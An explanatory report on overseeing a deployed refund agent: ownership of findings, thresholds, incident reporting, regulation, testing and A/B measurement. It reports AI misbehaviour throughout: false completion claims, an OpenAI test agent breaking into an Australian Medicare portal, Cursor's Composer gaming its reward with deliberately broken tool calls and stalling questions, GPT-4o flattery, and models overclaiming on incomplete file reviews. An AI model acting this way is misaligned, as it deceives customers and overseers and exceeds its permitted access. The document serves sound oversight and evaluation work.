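
The company needs a default owner for any finding that still has no identified cause after five working days, or that a team has sent back once. The developer's head of engineering is a sensible choice, because the developer can see the whole trajectory and controls how the model and the tools fit together. The head of engineering can limit the damage before knowing the cause, since a check against the payment system catches a false refund claim whatever caused it. He should also note what evidence was missing.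 Tang and colleagues suggest recording snapshots of the project's state, and the equivalent for a refund would be the payment record as it stood when the agent wrote its message.

### Limits that trigger action

Owners also need to know when a number is bad enough to act on. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. The company should set each limit, and the action that follows, before it sees the month's figures. Otherwise the people whose work is being judged will find reasons to accept a bad result.

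In the example, the audit estimated that 7.0% of completion claims were false, give or take 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 5.7% and 8.3%. If the limit is 5%, the whole range is above it and the owner should act. (An agent whose true rate was exactly 5% would produce such a result by chance about one month in 40.)

If the limit is 7.5%, the audit can't settle the question, because the range includes values above and below it. The company could narrow the margin to half a point by checking about 2,100 randomly chosen unflagged claims instead of 400, which would take its staff another 113 hours at four minutes per claim. The larger sample would settle the question only if the estimate stayed at 7.0%.

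The company should introduce the payment check without spending those hours on more checking, because the payment check saves 240 hours a month whether the true rate is 7.3% or 7.7%. More checking is worthwhile before an expensive action, such as withdrawing the agent altogether. A reasonable rule is to take cheap, reversible steps as soon as the range reaches the limit, and expensive ones only when the whole range is above it.

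One confirmed breach of permission or case of harm to outsiders should be enough to trigger action, so a percentage is the wrong kind of limit for these failures. If a company handled 10,000 tasks a month and acted only when 0.1% of them leaked passport details, it would not act until there had been ten leaks in a month.

### Borrowing from large software services

Engineers who run large websites use severity levels, error budgets and reviews without blame to decide who acts and how fast. All three can help a company that runs an agent, but the company would have to adapt them.

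A severity level indicates how urgent an incident is. At the refund company, level 1 could cover irreversible harm, harm to outsiders and any breach still in progress, and would mean waking the person on duty. Level 2 could cover customers missing money and would need attention the same day. Level 3, for things like a badly worded question, could wait for the weekly meeting. Whoever assigns the level should go by the worst plausible harm, because nobody knows the actual harm in the first hours.

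An error budget is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. Google's engineers popularised the idea. If a team promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed, the remaining 0.1% is the budget. The team can release new features until the budget runs out, and then it stops and works on reliability. This rule settles in advance an argument between people who want new features and people who want fewer failures.

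A 5% limit gives the refund agent a budget of 430 false claims a month. At 20 a day, the agent would use it up on day 22. But the company would find out only from the audit at the end of the month, whereas most of a website's failed requests show up as errors within seconds.

False claims also vary much more in correction time than failed page requests usually do. The 12 worst ones in the example took as long to correct as 384 ordinary ones. A budget in minutes of correction time would reflect this better than a count, and it should allow no irreversible harms.

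Stopping new releases is less effective for an agent than for a website. Changes cause many of a website's failures, but an agent can get worse without a release, for instance when customers start asking for something new. A freeze would then keep the faulty version in service. The freeze rule should therefore block new features but allow repairs.

The developer might also improve the number without improving anything else. If the agent writes "Your refund is being looked after", it makes fewer false claims but still leaves customers without their money. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this risk as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

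A blameless review reconstructs an incident on the assumption that people acted reasonably given what they knew, so that they will give honest accounts. An employee who approved 40 requests without reading them should be able to say so, because the company needs to know. The agent can also give an account, but a language model's explanation of its own error should be checked against the trajectory, like its other claims.

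Openness is harder between companies, where a developer that admits a fault may face a claim for damages. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure and promises of privacy to business customers among the reasons organisations withhold information. The contract can at least specify which records each side must hand over after an incident. Even a review that avoids blame must give each repair a named owner and a deadline.

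### The notice to the Australian government

Outsiders need the fastest warning because they may not know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines in an internal test broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. The agent had not yet been deployed as a product, but a deployer would have faced the same decisions about whom to tell and when.

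OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
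| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team begins to deal with the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole and takes the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

The portal stayed open for at least 34 days after the date by which OpenAI had certainly documented the incident, and OpenAI took 29 of those days to send its email. Somebody else could have used the hole during that time, because it required no account or password. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the break-in, which fell on 18 June in the United States.

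OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. (In both, OpenAI said it had found no access to patients' records.) Four weeks of checking had delayed the warning, and it was still inaccurate. A short email in August, with corrections to follow, would have been more useful.

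There can be a good reason to delay publicizing an incident. If OpenAI had published the details in August, attackers could have learned about the security hole. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect a third party on a "slow track", which Tom's Hardware says is for security reasons. But the same concern is a reason to tell the website's owner immediately, since the owner has to close the hole. A company should therefore set separate deadlines for warning the people affected and for telling the public.

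The Australian side lost time as well. OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. Services Australia then rated the incident as low-impact, and nine days passed between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. The rating was understandable if it referred only to the data, because nobody had found any stolen medical records, but it didn't account for a company's software breaking into a government system without anyone instructing it to. One participant in NIST's workshops had asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and said this was still unclear.

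OpenAI has since apologised and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), concedes that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and keep them up to date. It also said it would support laws requiring such reports.

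### Binding duties and advice

The European Union's AI Act has reporting rules of this kind, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that handles refunds would not normally count as high-risk. Three articles of the Act divide the work of monitoring and reporting for high-risk systems.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is a legal version of the rule that an owner needs the power to act as well as the duty. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

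Articles 72 and 73 cover the provider, which in the Act means the company that puts the system on the market. For an agent, this is usually the agent developer, not the company that trained the underlying model. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or property, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can submit an incomplete first report, so it can't justify a delay by saying it is still establishing the facts. The Act wouldn't have covered an internal test that affected an Australian website, but a 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI's email.

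None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Other laws already apply to the refund company. For example, if its agent sends one customer's passport details to another, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator under EU data-protection law.

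Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a section on dividing responsibilities within and outside an organisation. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that version 1.5, from May 2026, advises organisations to create a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The NIST report is even less prescriptive, since it describes gaps in current practice and imposes no duties.

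The table below lists the Act's main duties alongside a division of labour that would suit the refund agent. Much of the work in that case depends on contracts and good sense.

| | Binding under Articles 26, 72 and 73, for high-risk systems only | Advisable for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Nothing, unless it also supplies the finished system | Announce changes to the model, keep the old version available for a time and answer the developer's reports |
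| **Agent developer** | Monitor performance, report serious incidents and investigate them | Repair the agent, restore earlier versions and act as default owner |
| **Deployer** | Oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, suspend risky use and report incidents | Check outcomes, put customers' cases right, control permissions and warn outsiders |
| **User** | Nothing | Say what they want and object if they get something else |

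### How much to leave to users

Some deployers leave most of the correcting to users. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, most breakdowns did no damage to a system, partly because developers were reading along and stopped many errors before they spread. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do longer tasks with less supervision. Command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate more, already show early signs of trouble. When an agent damaged something in those sessions, the damage reached systems outside the project in 7.82% of cases, compared with 1.60% in code editors. Five of the 11 cases in the whole study that were hard to reverse had affected outside systems.

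A user's correction also tends to solve the problem only once. When a session had a breakdown, the next session on the same project also had one in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. Part of this difference may come from difficult projects or from developers who object more readily. Still, agents sometimes ignored the same instruction after repeated objections, and users cannot fix that by continuing to correct them.

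Customers are in a weaker position than developers because they can't inspect the payment system, and most don't know which rules the agent should have followed. A hotel that keeps a room for someone who has cancelled had no chance to object, because it isn't a user and never had a conversation with the agent.

Only users know what they wanted. A payment record can show that £180 went back to the right card, but not that the customer would have preferred a voucher. In 44.10% of the episodes in which a coding agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left out something important. If a company corrected such errors without asking the user, it would be replacing the agent's guess with its own.

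Users should decide what the goal is and whether the result suits them. The company should establish whether the agent did what it claimed to have done, because only the company has the records. The company can also make it easy for users to object. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* summarises the advice to tell users which actions an agent may take and to give them a person to turn to. When a user objects, the company should treat the objection as a finding and make someone responsible for it, so that the next user doesn't have to make the same complaint.

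## Changing the agent and checking that the change worked

Whoever takes responsibility for the false refund message has to find a change that stops it, then check that the change worked. A single good result proves little because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. A change that fixes this error may also damage something else.

### Reproducing the error

To reproduce the £180 case, the developer restores the conversation, the agent's instructions and the versions of its tools, and connects them to a simulated payment system that returns "awaiting approval". Suppose the agent claims that the refund has gone through in 14 of 20 runs (70%). If a changed agent makes no false claim in 20 runs, its true rate of false claims in this case could still be as high as about 14%, which would be a large improvement but not a complete fix. Rarer errors need more runs to test. If the original agent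 made the false claim about once in 20 runs, the developer would need about 60 clean runs to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen.

The developer should also test the exact version that customers use. Anthropic took over a week to find the bug that made Claude Code discard its old reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

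### Choosing the smallest effective change

A small change is easier to test and to undo than a large one. The refund company has five main options.

| Change | In the refund example | What it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer tool | The tool returns "NOT PAID: staff must approve this refund" | Other software that reads the old message |
| State check before the final message | A program blocks the claim if it finds no completed refund | True claims, when the payment system is slow |
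| Narrower permissions | The agent can request large refunds but not pay them | Speed, because staff have more to approve |
| New instructions | "Announce a refund only after the payment system confirms it" | Any other task, because the model reads the instruction every time |
| Retraining | Training rewards the model for reporting failures honestly | Almost anything |

Which of these changes will work depends mostly on what caused the error. The state check is the exception, and programmers can test it like ordinary software. Narrower permissions limit the cost of a wrong payment but don't make the agent more honest.

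Tools are worth checking even when they return no errors. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on models from several companies. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor engineers Heule and Katz, explains that OpenAI trained its models to edit files in one format and Anthropic trained its models to use another. Models from both companies can use either format, but they make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on.

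Instructions take minutes to write, so it's easy to underestimate their effect. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One test showed that the word limits had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew them four days after their release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions.

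The word limit caused the damage in combination with other changes to the instructions. A developer should therefore test each change by itself, then test the combined version that customers will receive.

### Adding the case to a permanent test set

The developer should add the reproduced case to a set of tests that they run before every release. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends testing specific behaviours, because a drop in an overall score doesn't show whether, for example, a coding agent skipped the project's tests before submitting its work. For the refund agent, the test would compare the final message with the payment record. A second test should cover a refund that did go through, because an agent that never confirmed any refund would pass the first test.

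The test should stay in the set even after someone removes the fix. In December 2024 Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word when generating text, and its engineers added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug, which then degraded answers from Claude Haiku 3.5. Before removing the refund agent's payment check, an engineer should rerun the cases that led to it with the check switched off.

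Passing old tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer has been adjusting the agent until it passes them. A simple precaution is to keep a third of the cases hidden from the people who change the agent. The test set also needs new cases, because customers start asking for different things. Cursor says its tests have to change as developers give agents longer tasks that involve more files and tools.

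The expected answers may also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a better solution, but an airline might prefer to close the loophole. Someone at the company using the agent has to decide whether such a solution counts as correct before the case goes back into the test set.

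A model that scores higher on benchmarks may not please users more. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared models in a coding agent that people were using for their own work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated the agent significantly lower (by 7.8%) when it ran on GPT-5. The researchers also grouped users' tasks by matching them to the seven benchmarks, and users preferred Claude in four of the groups. Some groups had only about 35 ratings, and users may have been satisfied with faulty code, so GPT-5 may still have written better programs.

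### Why simulated customers mislead

Testing with simulated customers is quick, but Zhou and colleagues found that agents tend to do better with them than with people. More realistic simulators are now available for coding, and they show how much test results depend on the simulator.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 programming tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated developer reveal the requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the original tasks and 26.7% of the gradual versions, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 percentage points and rose from last of the five models to third.

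The simulated developer was terse and critical, a style modelled on real coding sessions. In a matched comparison, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks with this developer and 29.3% with a neutral one who supplied the requirements more readily. The simulator also made mistakes. When Raghavendra and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of failure, about 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned. A company that counted those cases as the agent's mistakes would be trying to correct errors the agent hadn't made.

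Which agent does best can also depend on the length of the conversation. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn, with 31.9% of tasks solved. Claude Opus 5 led for most of the turns between the first and the eighth, and GPT-6 Astra led by the eighth, with 81.9%. If the refund company's customers usually give up after three messages, results after three turns are a better basis for choosing an agent than results after eight.

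Wu and colleagues based their simulated users on 20,859 real sessions, including how developers change the way they describe a problem from turn to turn. They fixed the sequence of styles for each task in advance, so every agent faced the same changes. The refund company could do the same when comparing two versions of its agent, which would at least remove one source of chance differences. But the simulated customers would still have no bank statements to check, so they'd never notice a missing refund on their own.

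### Releasing the change to some of the users

Only real customers can show how a change works in practice. The company might first give the new version to 5% of them, chosen at random, to limit the damage if something goes badly wrong. That group would bring about 117 tasks a week. A week without irreversible harm is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

The next stage is an A/B test, in which half of the customers get the new version and half keep the old one. Comparing this month with last month is much less reliable, because an airline strike could change the kind of refunds customers ask for. The company should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that somebody who comes back about the same refund gets the same version of the agent.

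Besides speed and cost, Heule and Katz at Cursor use such tests to measure how much of the agent's code remains in the project after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one A/B test, they tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, but dropped the idea because it made too little difference to justify the cost.

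Small releases can miss faults that affect few requests. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, at first only 0.8% of them. A routine load-balancing change then made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message misdirected. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had a much worse experience than the average would suggest.

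Anthropic releases changes to small groups before everyone else. Even so, two more bugs appeared that August, with different symptoms on different systems, and its tests didn't detect the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final score barely changes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic planned to run its tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because testing before release can't catch a fault that a later server change makes worse.

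After a release, the refund company can watch for tool errors, which are quick to count, but it still needs to audit completion claims. Heule and Katz calculate a normal error rate for each combination of tool and model, and an alert goes off when errors rise well above it. They treat any error of an unknown type as a bug. Cursor says these practices cut unexpected tool errors to about a tenth of their previous level.

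### How many claims to check

Suppose the company expects new instructions to reduce false claims from 7% to 5% of completion claims. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall if it is real (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference if there is none. The number of claims to check in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

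where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 7% and 5%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

or 4,400 claims in total. If a program can check every claim against the payment system, each group produces 4,300 claims a month, so the test takes about two weeks plus the five working days in which a refund may still arrive. If people have to check the claims at four minutes each, it takes about 290 hours. The staff in the example can check 1,260 a month, so they'd need three and a half months.

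If the company stopped after one month, it would have checked 630 claims in each group. Even if the rate of false claims really had fallen from 7% to 5%, the company would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting a statistically significant result, so an inconclusive result wouldn't mean that the instructions had failed. With that many claims, the test could reliably detect only a halving, from 7% to about 3.5%.

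Larger effects take far fewer checks to confirm. The payment check described earlier should reduce false claims to about 1.5% of all claims, and the company could confirm that reduction by checking roughly 210 claims in each group.

The company has to decide on the number in advance and wait until it has them all. If it checked the results every week for four weeks and stopped as soon as they seemed significant, a change with no effect would have about a 13% chance of looking like a success or a failure, instead of 5%.

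### What a team with less traffic can do

A company with 500 tasks a month has about 430 completion claims, or 215 for each version. It would need ten months to detect a fall from 7% to 5%, and by then the provider might have replaced the model. It could still confirm the effect of the payment check in a month. Small teams should therefore prefer changes with large effects and leave small wording changes to companies that can measure their effects.

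The team can also replay recorded tasks. For 100 past refunds, they restore the record as it was just before the agent's final message and have the old and new versions each write that message several times. Because both versions get the same customers, the comparison needs fewer cases than if each version got different ones. Replay works well for measuring false completion claims, since the customer's next reply doesn't matter, but badly for changes that affect the middle of a conversation, where a real customer would have responded differently to the new version.

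Another approach combines a few checked cases with a model's predictions for all the others. Chen and colleagues used it because only about 5% of their users rated the agent. They trained a model on 1,747 rated sessions to predict the rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded code near the end. Applied to the refund company's audit, the estimate would be

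share of false claims in the audited sample + λ × (average prediction for the other claims − average prediction for the audited sample)

If the predicted rate of false claims is lower in the audited sample than in the rest, the formula raises the estimate. The size of the correction depends on λ, which is larger when the predictions have tracked the audited results well.

Chen and colleagues report that adding predicted ratings to the real ones narrowed their confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average. Their predictions seem too weak to explain this, since their correlation with the real ratings was at most 0.29. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.29 narrows an interval by about 4%, and a 40% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.8. The method also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample, which is true of a random audit but not of the sessions that users choose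 to rate. The method is worth trying if a company already has a good classifier, but the company shouldn't plan on intervals 40% narrower.

A small team can sometimes reasonably act without a statistically significant result. The clearer tool message, for example, takes almost no effort to add, is easy to reverse and worked in the reproduced case. Waiting ten months for proof would harm customers more than the change could.

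### When the measure becomes the target

A successful test may show only that the agent has improved the number the company was watching. Suppose false claims fall from 600 a month (7% of completion claims) to 400 (about 5%). At least three different changes in the agent could produce that result.

| | Before | More honest | Vaguer | Gives up sooner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Goal achieved** | 8,200 | 8,200 | 8,200 | 7,600 |
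| **False completion claims** | 600 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Honest failures** | 900 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,700 |
| **Failures without a clear claim** | 300 | 300 | 500 | 300 |

The more honest agent now reports 200 failures that it used to claim as completed tasks, which saves 6,200 minutes a month based on the correction times calculated earlier. The vaguer agent replaces 200 false claims with evasive wording, which doesn't help those customers. The agent that gives up sooner passes staff 600 tasks that it could have completed, and correcting its failures takes 2,200 more minutes a month than before. The company can tell the three apart only if it looks at honest failures and the goal achievement rate as well as false claims.

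A team that aims to reduce the number of questions an agent asks also needs to track its error rate. If the refund agent stopped asking its 1,700 monthly questions, it would save 3,400 minutes but make 200 errors that take about 8,400 minutes to correct. If the team aims for higher ratings, it needs to run state checks, because customers give good ratings when the agent falsely claims to have completed a task, until they find out.

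In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

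The training also taught Composer to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so those failures couldn't lower the model's reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The refund company could create the same loophole by leaving timed-out tasks out of its audit, since an agent that timed out on every difficult refund would then appear to have improved.

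Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the training didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. OpenAI found a similar behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which asked for unnecessary confirmation. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists such requests among the deceptive behaviours it tests for.

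Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This holds for a broken tool call, which a developer sees at once, but much less for a false refund message. Cursor collects most of its feedback within an hour, and in that time a customer who has read "Your refund has gone through" is likely to reply with thanks. An agent trained on such replies would learn to make more false claims.

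### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot rather than an agent, but the case shows that a bad change can pass several kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

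The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not estimate how much of the effect came from the ratings.

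OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

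The A/B test couldn't have provided much protection, because it judged the model partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. A check needs information that the training or the developer hasn't already used as a target. For the refund agent, that information comes from the payment record, and perhaps from a few experienced staff who read conversations and can delay a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem even when the A/B test looks good.

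### Training models to admit failure

Providers can also train a model to report its failures. OpenAI did this in response to o3's false claims about its own work. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have. For other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed the image that a question was about. It then compared how often GPT-5 and o3 gave deceptive answers.

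| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training. OpenAI also used a program to look for deception in both models' written reasoning, in conversations chosen to represent real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In OpenAI's trials, the program found 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of what it flagged was deceptive. If its error rates were the same for both models, false alarms can't explain the fall. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on impossible tasks.

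A year later, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested three GPT-5.6 models on long file reviews. When the models left a review incomplete, their reports were misleading 93.6% of the time, falsely claiming a complete review in 48.4% of incomplete reviews and not mentioning the gap in 45.2%. The paper notes that OpenAI released these models after it had begun training for honest admissions, and suggests that a narrow correction is unlikely to solve the problem.

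The 93.6% result doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody ran o3 or GPT-5 on the same reviews for comparison. OpenAI may also have changed its training several times between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

The tasks also differed. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do something impossible, whereas the file reviews were feasible but long and tedious. That training might teach a model to report a missing image but not to report that it had stopped reading after 136 of 221 files.

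The 93.6% also combines reports that falsely claimed a complete review with reports that left the gap unmentioned, and the training may have affected the two differently. The three Claude models in the study falsely claimed a complete review in 65% of their incomplete reviews, more often than the GPT-5.6 models, but left the gap unmentioned in only 8%. Training against false statements could have made the GPT models say less about what they had skipped without making them admit it. Differences in the companies' products or in how the models write could equally explain the pattern.

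The result does show that GPT-5.6's training was not enough to make these models reliable about long file reviews. To find out what the training on impossible tasks contributed, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one model, one with those tasks and one without, and run both on the same reviews. A refund company faces the same problem when its provider announces a more honest model. It can keep half its customers on the old model for a few weeks and check both groups' refunds.
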